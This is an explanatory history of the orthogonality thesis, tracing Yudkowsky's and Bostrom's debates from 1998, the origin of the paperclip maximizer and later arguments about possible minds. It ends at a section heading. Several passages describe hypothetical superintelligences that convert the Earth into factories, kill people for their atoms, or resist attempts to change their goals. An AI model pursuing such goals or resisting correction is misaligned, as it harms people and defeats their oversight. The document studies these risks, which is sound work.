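# How the orthogonality thesis took shape: from paperclip arguments to Bostrom's claim about what is possible in principle

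## What does it mean to say that intelligence and goals are independent?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that how capable an artificial agent is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately aims at. Bostrom gave the standard version in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he wrote that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". He therefore warned against assuming that a very intelligent machine would share the concerns people associate with wisdom, such as curiosity, humility or kindness.

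The word "orthogonal" comes from geometry, where it describes lines that meet at a right angle. Bostrom pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Each point pairs a level of intelligence with a final goal, and he claimed that an agent could have nearly any such pairing. The graph is only illustrative, because goals cannot be ordered along a line the way temperatures can.

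Bostrom's claim is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so the word "independent" can mislead. In statistics, two things are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other. A car factory may be able to paint any model in any colour and still paint every fast car red. Similarly, every superintelligent machine ever built could turn out kind, and an unkind one would still have been possible.

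### The people and the institutions

The thesis took shape between two small organisations, one American and one in Oxford. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the American one, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the institute's own history, the founders first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but within about three years they turned to the problem of giving such an AI human values. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had acquired the institute's annual conference and that the two organisations' names were too easy to confuse.

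Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI between 2006 and 2012, and the community blog LessWrong grew out of them. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title summarizes his current view of superintelligent AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilisation. It closed on 16 April 2024. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's researchers, lists the orthogonality thesis among the discussions in the early AI safety community that the institute "formalized". Bostrom's 2012 paper appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines*, and he took the argument to a wide public in his bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). That book began as a single chapter of a planned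 book on existential risk.

Stuart Armstrong joined the Oxford institute as a technical AI safety researcher around the time it turned towards AI in 2011. His *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) gave the thesis a longer and more technical defence than Bostrom's. In a note above the draft he posted online, he explained that he was writing mainly for philosophers, and against the instinct that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and all would be well.

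### Intelligence, goals and superintelligence

By intelligence Bostrom meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is narrower than everyday usage. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, illustrates the difference with a person whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. Some philosophers would call that person irrational because of the desire itself, but economists generally would not, because they ask whether a person's preferences are consistent and whether the person acts on them. Bostrom's usage is close to the economists', but he also requires an intelligent agent to be good at getting what it wants. Armstrong thought the word "intelligence" carried too many associations. He would have preferred "efficiency" and kept "intelligence" only because it was the established term.

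Anyone who counts good judgement about which goals to pursue as part of intelligence will find the orthogonality thesis false almost at once. But their disagreement with Bostrom is, at least at first, about what the word "intelligence" means.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page he edits with others, imagined an alien who pays people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would start making paperclips, and would be good at it, but they would do it for the money and what it buys. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would also have to work out how many paperclips each course of action would produce and which would produce the most. The planning is the same in both cases, but the agent's reasons end with the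 paperclips, while people have a further reason for making them. Instrumental goals also come and go as an agent learns more, while the final goal gives it the reason to change them. For example, a paperclip maker may switch from steel to brass if steel runs short, because it still wants to make paperclips.

It can be hard to tell whether a machine has goals. Under Armstrong's rough test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, if it ends up making ice cream whatever happens, making ice cream is one of its goals.

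A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field. Armstrong defines a superhuman AI in much the same way, adding that it would do the best research, write the most successful novels and run companies better than any person. Benevolence, another recurring term in this debate, means caring about the welfare of humans or other beings, or reliably acting as if one did. The definition covers behavior as well as caring because a machine might treat people well without having anything that could be called caring.

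### One search, three scoring rules

A simple planning program illustrates the separation between intelligence and goals. The planner predicts what each available plan would bring about, scores each predicted result, and carries out the plan with the highest score. Suppose it has three plans that differ in how many paperclips they produce and how many lives they save.

| Plan | Paperclips | Lives saved | Score if only paperclips count | Score if only lives count | Score if the two are multiplied |
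|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| C | 10 | 80 | 10 | 80 | 800 |

The planner picks plan A if only paperclips count and plan C if only lives count. If the score is paperclips multiplied by lives, so that a plan with zero of either scores zero, it picks plan B. All three runs use the same predictions and the same procedure for finding the highest score. A programmer could turn the paperclip planner into the life-saving planner by changing only the line that calculates the score.

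The change can be very slight. Let the score be the number of paperclips plus some fixed weight for each life. At a weight of 11, plan A beats plan C by 900 to 890. At a weight of 12, plan C beats plan A by 970 to 900. (Plan B never wins under a rule of this kind: it needs a weight above 16 to beat plan A and a weight below 3 to beat plan C.)

Skill can also vary while the goal stays fixed. If the paperclip planner had worse foresight and expected plan A to yield 50 paperclips instead of the actual 900, it would choose plan B and end up with 100. Its goal would be the same but its results would be much worse, which is what less intelligence means on Bostrom's definition.

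Decision theory has a general version of this independence. An expected utility maximizer is an agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each available strategy, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then follows the strategy with the highest total. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, pointed out that this method "is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes". For example, three outcomes can be ranked in six ways, leaving ties aside, and each ranking can be produced by some utility function. As Tarsney says, expected utility maximization is a real assumption about how an agent reasons from ends to means, but it leaves open what the ends are.

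The example is easy because its scoring rule is kept separate from everything else. Armstrong granted that for an AI built this way, with a utility function written into the program, the thesis would be "trivially true". He then set the case aside because neural networks, evolved programs and human beings have no such separate part. A neural network acquires its abilities and any aims it has through adjustments to the same connections, so nobody can change its aims by replacing one line of code. Changing such a system's aims might also damage its abilities, or some aims might never arise from training. The example of three plans in a table isn't evidence for or against either possibility.

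*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes this point much further. It argues that the "absolute separation" of intelligence from values is an assumption of classical decision theory that does not fit minds as they arise in practice. On its account, what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence involves values from the start. That is a good reason not to read the table as a model of an animal, and perhaps not of a trained network. It is a weaker reason to think that no agent could have the two as separate parts, which someone who denies Bostrom's claim would have to show.

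### A ladder of four claims

People who argue about the orthogonality thesis often have different claims in mind. Four of them need to be kept apart.

1. The no-guarantee claim: intelligence does not guarantee benevolence.
2. The existence claim: an intelligent agent with nearly any final goal could exist.
3. The buildability claim: humans could build such an agent, with nearly any final goal.
4. The forecast: the AI that people do build will probably have a bad goal.

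Bostrom's thesis is the existence claim. When writers speak of the weak version of the thesis they mean this claim, with nothing added about how likely such agents are or how easy they would be to build. Yudkowsky also describes a strong version, on which an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder to make than the difficulty of the goal itself requires. (Armstrong uses "strong" differently, for a fuller thesis than the one he thought he could establish about AIs that humans might build.)

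The no-guarantee claim could be true even if the existence claim were false. Yudkowsky rejects, for example, the view that every AI ends up pursuing only its own survival, whatever its makers intended. If that view were correct, intelligence would not guarantee benevolence, but a superintelligence devoted to paperclips, or to human welfare, would be impossible. The two claims also need different evidence. One brilliant and callous agent is enough to establish the no-guarantee claim. Armstrong opened his paper with scientists of widely varying moral character, from the humanitarian Darwin to Shirō Ishii, whom he counted among the few who had shown "genuinely evil behaviour". He claimed only that such examples "hint" at the wider thesis, which is about right, because they were all humans with human goals, however different those goals were.

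An agent with a particular goal might be possible in principle but out of reach, because it would take too much computing power or because no construction method available to humans leads to it. Similarly, a perfect chess strategy exists mathematically, but nobody knows how to write it down. Armstrong argued separately about which agents can exist and which ones we could build. He thought the thesis looked most vulnerable for superhuman AI, because the process that produced such a system, perhaps directed evolution or repeated self-improvement, might never reach some of the possible goals. Bostrom made a related point in a footnote, writing that the logical possibility of a combination of goal and intelligence does not make it "practically easy" to give a superintelligent agent a goal of one's choosing, even for people who know how to produce the intelligence.

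The fact that an AI with bad goals could be built is also not enough to predict that one will be, just as engineers' ability to build a bridge that will fall down is no reason to expect the next bridge to fall. Yudkowsky says explicitly that orthogonality is not about whether any researcher would want to make a paperclip-making AI or a nice one. Armstrong observed that a specific team will build the first such AIs by specific methods, and that the AIs' goals will probably fall within a narrow range. He concluded that the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that intelligence will not supply good goals for them. Predicting trouble requires a further premise, which Tarsney calls "alignment difficulty": it is hard to give an artificial agent the values one wants, or at least hard to be confident of having done so before releasing it. He thinks it is currently unclear whether that premise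 is true.

The first three claims support one another in the other direction. Whatever humans could build could exist, and if agents with nearly any goal could exist, then some of them would be intelligent without being benevolent. The forecast is somewhat separate. If every AI ended up caring only about its own survival, the forecast might well be correct, but the buildability claim would be false. So someone can reject the orthogonality thesis and still expect AI to go badly, or accept it and be quite hopeful.

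### Three terms from moral philosophy

The existence claim is related to an old argument about whether knowing what is right makes a person want to do it. This report uses three terms from that argument.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. A realist who believes slavery is wrong believes it would still be wrong if everyone approved of it. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* describes such truths as facts "out there" for someone to discover.

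Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby at least somewhat motivated to do it. If a man says he ought to visit his sick brother but feels no motivation to go, an internalist will doubt that he means it. Yudkowsky distinguishes this view, which is about what a speaker is doing in calling something right, from the stronger view that what is right must motivate every possible mind that understands it. He found no standard name for the stronger view, so he calls it "universalist moral internalism".

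The Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, is the view that beliefs never move an agent to act without some desire. The belief that a bridge is unsafe keeps a walker off it only because the walker wants to stay alive. Two people can agree on every fact about the bridge and behave differently if one of them does not care about falling.

A philosopher can hold some of these views without the others. A realist, for instance, may accept the Humean theory and say that moral truths exist but motivate only those who already want to do right. The combination that matters for the existence claim is realism with universalist internalism. If moral truths exist, and understanding them motivates any mind, then an agent intelligent enough to understand them could not have just any final goal, unless it had some other desire strong enough to outweigh that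 motivation.

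## How did a superintelligence that wants only paperclips enter the discussion?

In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky expected moral truth to motivate any mind intelligent enough to find it. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, a 2008 blog post, he recalled believing that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what was right better than people do. On that view, there could be no paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, because it would eventually realize that paperclips do not matter that much and stop making them. Yudkowsky had changed his mind by the time the paperclip example appeared in 2003.

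### The case for letting a superintelligence decide

Yudkowsky's early writing is about the Singularity, the moment when technology produces minds smarter than human ones. In November 1996 he announced a web page offering an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible (Yudkowsky, 1996). It was interim because he did not claim to know the real one. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role is "to become or create our successors", and that people alive at the time might live to see the ultimate ends of existence, whatever those were.

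He reconstructed the argument behind this in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another 2008 post. If life has no meaning, then no outcome is better than any other and nothing anyone does makes a difference, so people can ignore that possibility when deciding what to do. They should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they do not know what it is. People have argued about it for so long that the problem is probably too hard for humans, so they need a superintelligence to solve it. To anyone who feared that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity, he answered that either this would be the right thing to do, or nothing is right, in which case building the machine could not be wrong.

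The step about ignoring a possibility is arithmetically sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that life has a meaning, and that in that case building a superintelligence is worth 100 and waiting is worth 20. If every outcome is worth zero in the other 90% of cases, the expected value is 10 for building and 2 for waiting. With a 1% chance, the figures are 1 and 0.2. Building has five times the expected value of waiting at any chance above zero.

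Yudkowsky admitted in the same post that he did not trust his memory of the argument and could not bear to reread his old writing, but his texts from the time do contain the argument. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) lists reasons why superintelligences might leave humanity alone and gives one of them, "Life is meaningless", a moderate probability. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to become inactive if it grew certain that all goals had zero value. He did not worry about this, because the possibility "cancels out of distribution-of-effort calculations".

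Yudkowsky was less certain in his old messages than in his recollections. He and Bostrom both wrote to the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for radical technology argued about the future. In December 1998, in a thread titled *Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that if something is objectively the moral thing to do, people can rely on superintelligences to follow the same reasoning. But he added that if morality did not bind superintelligences, "we have a REAL problem", and that he saw no way to find out except by trying. A few months later, Yudkowsky (1999) told another list member that with enough superintelligence the two of them would reach "the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with". In the next paragraph he allowed that even very advanced minds might depend on their starting conditions, so he knew that he was betting on moral convergence.

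### "Right" and "compelling to every mind"

In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he later wrote that his mistake was to equate what is right with a "universally compelling argument", an argument that would move any possible mind. On that definition, if no such argument exists, nothing is right and nothing matters. But someone who thinks slavery is wrong does not usually mean that every possible alien or computer would feel moved to oppose it. People can also care whether they live without believing that some proof would persuade any machine to spare them.

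Without that definition, the calculation favors waiting. In the 90% of cases where no argument moves every mind, a possibility Yudkowsky had ignored, people would still rather live than die. Suppose that in those cases waiting is worth 50 to them, and building is worth 0 because the machine kills them. Building still has an expected value of 10, but these cases raise the expected value of waiting to 47.

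He found a related confusion in his idea of utility. He had pictured it as a sort of substance that outcomes contain in varying amounts, so he took "life is meaningless" to mean that every outcome contained none. But only differences between outcomes matter to a choice, so the possibility would cancel out just as well if every outcome had a utility of 100. He needed to show that people would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another, and the absence of a universally compelling argument does not show that.

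### Bostrom's objections in 1998

Bostrom (1998), then at the London School of Economics, objected in the same thread. He first challenged the premise that nobody knows what the objective morality is, pointing out that probably everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If people already know some moral truths, he argued, one of them may be that those now alive should get the chance to survive the Singularity. It would then be right to postpone the Singularity by a year if the delay greatly improved their chances. Yudkowsky replied that if this was really the moral thing to do, superintelligences would see it too.

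That reply only works if superintelligences act on the moral truths they discover. Bostrom questioned this next, in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and answered. Bostrom was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". Some very intelligent humans are very wicked, he observed, and he saw no reason why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. A sufficiently intelligent being might well recognize good and bad, but whether it would be motivated to act accordingly was "a different question". He concluded that designers should build strong moral drives into superintelligences. Bostrom was already making the no-guarantee claim here, fourteen years before his paper on the orthogonality thesis.

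Yudkowsky called the proposal "exactly the wrong answer", because he expected designers to specify the values badly. If they built a machine that placed a great value on human survival but defined "human" too rigidly, it might keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them to change themselves, even to relieve their boredom. Many later warnings about AI take this form, but Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion, that programmers should give the AI no particular set of answers and have it look for the correct ones. That protects people from the designers' mistakes only if there are correct answers and the machine acts on them once it finds them.

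Bostrom replied the next day that people should define a moral system that places great value on human survival, then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He conceded that a mistake might end humanity, but he thought safeguards could reduce the danger, such as a clause that let democratic decisions by humans overrule the other rules. A day later he added that he meant choosing the machines' values wisely, not coercing them, so that they would not want to hurt anyone. He did not base the plan on moral realism, and he wrote on 9 December that he was not claiming that there are objective truths in ethics.

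### What changed Yudkowsky's mind

These objections did not persuade Yudkowsky in 1998. He writes in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that his doubts began in 2000, when he thought that Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute, would probably prefer not to die even if life were meaningless. Yudkowsky did not want Atkins to regret his help, so he began to look for fallback values that an AI could have in case superintelligences "don't produce their own motivations from pure logic".

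He saw this as a small repair to a theory he still believed, but it required him to work out, for the first time, how a programmer would put a morality into a machine. He later thought that this work had changed his mind, and that his reasons for starting it did not matter.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, also from 2008, he described the last step of the change. For a science-fiction story, he had imagined a device that uses a physical effect to force a particular outcome, and so the earlier events that lead to it, without any thinking. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which also produces very unlikely results without thinking. From these three examples he developed the general idea of an optimization process, one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

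Like the planner that can count either paperclips or lives, an AI built on this idea will steer the world toward a different outcome if someone gives it a different utility function. It won't check whether its goal is worth pursuing unless somebody builds in a part that does.

Yudkowsky then realized that his old AI design would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools such as "computers without programs to run", presumably because an AI looking for an unknown meaning of life would collect whatever might help with any goal. In 1998 he had expected that a superintelligence would become inactive if it found no such meaning.

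The order of these events is clearer than their dates, though Yudkowsky wrote that he was unsure of both. A commenter on his post remembered the change as coming about a year earlier than Yudkowsky did. Another commenter, Roko, objected that not every mind is an optimization process of this kind, and that his own was not. But the existence claim requires only that a mind of this kind could be superintelligent.

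### Designing benevolence: *Creating Friendly AI*

The Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* on 15 June 2001. In this book-length text, Yudkowsky (2001) described the design features and architecture "required to produce a benevolent" AI. He thought that whether an AI would be helpful or hostile depended on its design. He also thought that an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's, in ways its designers could influence, and that this was a reason to reject some fears about AI as well as some hopes. One chapter is titled "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait", and others argue against the idea that machines would retaliate or rebel as people do.

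He called an AI "Friendly" if its actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The term described the AI's behavior and did not require any particular inner mechanism, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. Whatever made the AI friendly had to work at every level of intelligence, so he ruled out any method that relies on the AI being stupid or believing something false. Such a method would eventually fail as the AI improved.

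Yudkowsky used an imaginary planet to illustrate what intelligence could contribute. Two political factions there fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly AI in charge of traffic would find out which side is safer and send the cars there, without needing to be told the answer. But its intelligence settles the dispute only because it already wants fewer accidents, and an AI that wanted more accidents could use the same research to cause them.

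In 2001 he still hoped that the machine would correct its makers' moral mistakes, but he now saw this as an ideal for designers to aim at, where in 1998 he had expected it of superintelligences in general. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI, he wrote, would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If somebody later found a better philosophy of friendliness, it would redesign itself to match.

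The same text contains a forerunner of the paperclip story. Yudkowsky imagined a sceptic describing an AI that people ask to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The AI turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware for the task and exterminates humanity in the process. He answered that the story shocks people only because everyone who hears it knows that this behavior is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood the judgement behind that reaction might need no special restrictions.

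That is a fair reply about an AI that already wants to be friendly. An AI that only wanted the proof could understand exactly why people would object and carry on. Yudkowsky recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that in 2001 he did not think he knew whether a superintelligence could turn everything it could reach into paperclips, and that he had recommended Friendly AI mainly as a way to be sure. So in 2001 he was planning for the possibility that intelligence would not bring benevolence, while he was still undecided about the existence claim. (He was using the paperclips with hindsight there, so the remark does not show that he had thought of them by 2001.)

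### Who first wrote about paperclips?

The earliest known paperclip maximizer seems to be in a message that Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. He expected the hostile AIs he had in mind to have none of the qualities under discussion "except for pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He mentioned the example in passing and did not present it as new. In 1999 he had described humanity's role in the cosmos as creating its successors, but he was now warning that a successor might have nothing admirable about it except its intelligence.

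Bostrom used the example between four and five months later, at a conference in Baden-Baden in the summer of 2003. His paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), cites two of Yudkowsky's works, including *Creating Friendly AI*, but credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky has said that as far as he knows the idea was his. The LessWrong wiki page *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* also credits him with the first mention.

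Yudkowsky's use is the earliest known public one, but the dates don't show who thought of it first. Academics usually finish conference papers some months before the conference, and nobody has established when Bostrom wrote this one. His reference list dates *Creating Friendly AI* to 2003, two years too late. He may have taken that date from the web version, in which case he was still working on the paper in 2003. But he may also have added the reference afterwards, since he describes the text on his website as a slightly revised version of the one in the proceedings.

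The two men had been arguing about superintelligence since at least 1998. Either could have picked up the example from the other in a conversation or private message, or they could have thought of it separately. Yudkowsky also remembers writing an earlier message about paperclips, but nobody seems to have found it. In a message probably from February 2004 on SL4, another mailing list, he casually mentioned "making lots of paperclips" as an alternative to creating a stable Friendly AI.

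### A mistaken instruction or a goal that nobody chose

In Bostrom's paper, well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake in designing" a superintelligence's goal system. The result could be a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Many readers have taken this as a story about somebody who tells a machine to make paperclips and forgets to mention everything else that matters. AI researchers call giving an AI the wrong goal an outer alignment failure.

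According to the wiki page, Yudkowsky later said he had meant an inner alignment failure, in which people try to give the AI some other goal but its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to them. The AI would want tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips, and would not care about holding paper together. The page has a new name because of this clarification.

Suppose a stationery company tells its AI to maximize paperclip production, and the AI covers the planet with factories. The company could have avoided this by stating its goal more carefully. A second company trains an AI to answer customers' letters, and the AI ends up caring only about some tiny twisted shape. Better wording would not have helped, because the AI never acquired the goal the company was trying to give it.

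The 2003 texts do not fully support either reading. Yudkowsky's message does not explain how the AIs came to want paperclips, so it neither confirms nor contradicts his later account of what he intended. Bostrom's wording is broader than the popular story, because programmers who make a big mistake in designing a goal system might write down the wrong goal or build a system that drifts to a goal nobody wrote down.

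Still, Bostrom seems to have had something close to the mistaken instruction in mind. He warned that people should be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it". He also recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit structure with a clearly identified top goal, and in such a system it is natural to picture the error as the wrong top goal.

Both versions of the accident depend on the possibility that Yudkowsky had discounted in 1998. If any superintelligence would work out what is right and do it, the machine would correct itself, whether or not its makers had chosen the bad goal. The example therefore depends on the existence claim but does not prove it. Someone who believes that sufficient intelligence brings good motives will say that the story describes an impossible machine.

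### What Bostrom called "perfectly possible"

Bostrom had introduced the paperclips earlier in the paper, in a passage about why artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity, with no wish to rebel. In the next sentence, he wrote that it also "seems perfectly possible" to have one whose only goal is "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible.

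Of the four claims, Bostrom's "perfectly possible" is an early form of the existence claim. He was describing what kinds of minds could exist, and he did not say how likely they were. The words "completely arbitrary" make the claim nearly as general as his 2012 wording, although he did not specify which goals they cover. He gave no argument for the claim there, but reported how things seemed to him and relied on readers to agree.

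Bostrom went further by suggesting that a programmers' mistake could produce a paperclip maximizer. If so, humans could build one, at least by accident. This buildability claim covers only one goal, and he did not predict that the accident would happen. He concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help protect them from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

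Bostrom also thought that a paperclip maximizer would resist any attempt to change its goal. An agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time, so if its top goal is X, and changing itself to want Y would make X less likely, it has a reason not to change. Bostrom's example was a superintelligence that starts out friendly, which can be expected to stay friendly. By the same reasoning, one that starts out wanting paperclips will go on wanting them. He applied this only to minds with a definite top goal. Humans have many competing desires and may not have a top goal.

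This explains why a paperclip maximizer would not decide to want something better, but it leaves open whether moral understanding could give it a new motive directly. A universalist internalist can agree that no agent would choose to abandon its top goal and still hold that anyone who grasps a moral truth starts to care about it, whether or not they choose to.

In the same paper, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could surpass people at ethics, at least to the extent that ethics is "a cognitive pursuit". He meant that if moral questions have correct answers that can be found through reasoning and evidence, a superintelligence would find them more reliably. People could ask it how they would judge an outcome if they had more intelligence, better memories and a very long time to think. They could also ask it what they had really meant by a badly worded request.

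These expectations are consistent with the paperclip example if knowing what is right is separate from wanting to do it, as Bostrom had suggested in 1998. A paperclip maximizer could understand morality better than any human philosopher and use that knowledge only to predict how people will react to its factories. It would also know that its programmers had never wanted the factories. A superintelligence would help people correct a bad instruction only if it already wanted to do what they meant, which is why Bostrom thought the choice of its first top goal was "of the utmost importance". In 2003 he did not defend the claim that moral knowledge is separate from motivation. Yudkowsky argued for it in his 2008 essays on possible minds, and Bostrom did so in a 2012 paper.

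## How did the Singularity Institute argue that intelligence does not bring benevolence?

In 2003 Bostrom said only that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips seemed possible. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, tried to explain why people find such a machine hard to believe in. His draft, dated 31 August 2006, was written as a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković and Oxford University Press published in 2008. Yudkowsky (2007) also put the draft on his website for anyone to copy.

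Yudkowsky's chapter opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. They ask what "AIs" will want, as if AIs were a single kind of thing. Humans all share one brain architecture, but "artificial intelligence" covers any mind that somebody could program. Yudkowsky therefore advised against looking for reasons why optimization processes in general would be friendly. Natural selection, for example, is neither friendly nor hostile to the creatures it shapes. He thought people should instead choose a particular design that they had good reason to expect would have good effects.

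He did predict that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, and that this would kill everyone unless the AI took the effect on living things into account when choosing its actions. The AI would not need to hate people to kill them, because they are made of atoms that it could use "for something else".

It is a separate question how likely an AI is to lack that regard, and the chapter describes two ways it could happen. In a philosophical failure, people build what they meant to, but it turns out to be the wrong thing. Yudkowsky compared this to supporting communism in the mistaken belief that it would make people happier and richer. In a technical failure, the system does not work as its makers expected, for example because they tested it in one setting and used it in another.

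### Counting possible minds

In 2008 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a series of blog posts. He asked readers to picture mind design space, the set of all possible minds, as a large sphere. All humans fit into a tiny dot, which lies within a larger region of minds that are smarter than people but still recognizably persons. Most of the sphere lies outside both. Two AI designs, he wrote, might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which at least use the same molecular machine to supply their cells with energy. (A reader objected that shared parts prove little about similarity, since every English text contains the word "the" and *Hamlet* is still more like a Russian play than like an English menu.)

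In the book version of *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, on the website Read the Sequences, he then considered only minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits (125 gigabytes) or less. There are 2 to the power of a trillion different strings of that length, a number with about 301 billion digits. This is roughly the upper limit on the number of such minds, because many strings describe no mind and some describe the same one.

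One exception disproves a claim about all minds, while one example proves a claim about some mind. Yudkowsky concluded that every statement of the form "all minds do X" has "two to the trillionth chances to be false", and that every "some mind does X" statement has as many chances to be true. This seemed to imply that for any argument, however convincing people find it, at least one possible mind rejects it.

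That would follow if each mind had its own small chance of being an exception. Suppose each mind independently has a 1% chance of rejecting some argument. The probability that every mind accepts it is 92% for eight minds, about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand, and practically zero for 2 to the power of a trillion.

But a necessary truth has no exceptions, even when it covers infinitely many cases. For example, every whole number whose digits add up to a multiple of three is divisible by three. Someone who thinks that understanding a moral truth must motivate any mind believes that an unmoved mind is impossible in the same way, so pointing to the number of minds does not answer them. Yudkowsky claimed that for almost any "logically consistent" property, some mind has it, but the two sides disagree about whether a mind can consistently understand a moral truth without being motivated by it.

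Counting possible minds does give people a reason to be careful. Someone who has noticed only that a certain argument moves every person they know has observed a few human minds, and should not assume that the argument would move every possible mind. To make that claim, they need to explain why there could be no exception.

The count is even weaker evidence about which minds people will build. Most strings of letters are gibberish, but most library books are readable because authors do not choose letters at random. The count also depends on how one describes the minds. Suppose a computer reads a program and ignores whatever follows it. A mind with a 1,000-bit program then has 1,024 times as many trillion-bit descriptions as a mind with a 1,010-bit program, because ten more bits at the end of the string can vary. This does not mean that programmers are 1,024 times as likely to build the mind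 with the shorter program.

### The little gray man

In the same post, Yudkowsky made a better argument that does not require counting. Suppose a certain transistor in an artificial mind puts out +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build an almost identical mind with a tiny trapdoor under that transistor. Just as the transistor is about to put out +3 volts, a little gray man climbs out and sets the output to -3 volts, so the second mind rejects the argument.

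Both machines obey the laws of physics. The argument could persuade every possible mind only if something nobody had built appeared inside the second machine and stopped the gray man. Yudkowsky concluded that being compelling "is a property of minds that process arguments", not of arguments on their own.

He argued that "the code is the AI", so there is no separate servant who can read the program's instructions, decide that they are unreasonable and refuse. A programmer can write an AI that reviews its own code, but somebody also has to write the code that does the reviewing.

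The same is true of learning from evidence. Suppose two reasoners draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One follows a rule devised by the mathematician Laplace, adds one to the number of red balls drawn and two to the total, and puts the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7. Yudkowsky pointed out that the other can follow the laws of probability just as strictly and arrive at 2/7, for example if it was certain from the start that the barrel held six balls of each color and that nobody was putting any back. Two red and five white balls would then remain. Without any starting assumptions, neither reasoner could draw a conclusion.

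The gray man, an imagined saboteur under a machine's transistors, is a counterexample to the claim that some moral argument would persuade every physically possible mind. But he could also make a machine reject a proof in arithmetic, and few people would doubt arithmetic as a result. Yudkowsky agreed that this was no reason to give up on objectivity, and wrote that it cannot depend on persuading every mind. A believer in moral truth can therefore reply that the claim was only about rational minds, and that a machine sabotaged in this way is not one.

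So it matters whether a mind can reject a moral argument without becoming less intelligent. A machine that rejects arithmetic will miscount its paperclips and make fewer of them, but one that understands why people object to its factories and does not care seems to predict and plan just as well. If intelligence means skill at prediction and planning, this difference supports Yudkowsky. It does not settle the question for people who think that responding to moral reasons is part of being rational.

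Yudkowsky thought that belief in the servant behind the program led people to make two mistakes. Some believed that any AI would inevitably discover a great moral principle, so nobody needed to program it in. Others made the milder mistake of hoping that an AI left completely free would find its own way to virtue. He included his 1996 self in the second group.

### Fox and Shulman's three routes

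A critic could accept all this and still expect intelligence to improve an agent's conduct in practice. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute that year, discussed this possibility at a European conference on computing and philosophy in October 2010. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways intelligence might lead to good conduct. An intelligent agent might treat people well because it benefits from doing so, acquire a lasting disposition to treat them well, or come to value their welfare for its own sake. They argued that a highly intelligent AI could not be expected to become benevolent in any of these ways unless people deliberately designed it to.

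The paper takes up only six pages of the proceedings. LessWrong's wiki entry *Benevolence*, last updated in November 2012, covers much the same ground and cites the paper. On his website's *AI Risk* page, Fox lists the entry among his articles.

#### Treating people well because it pays

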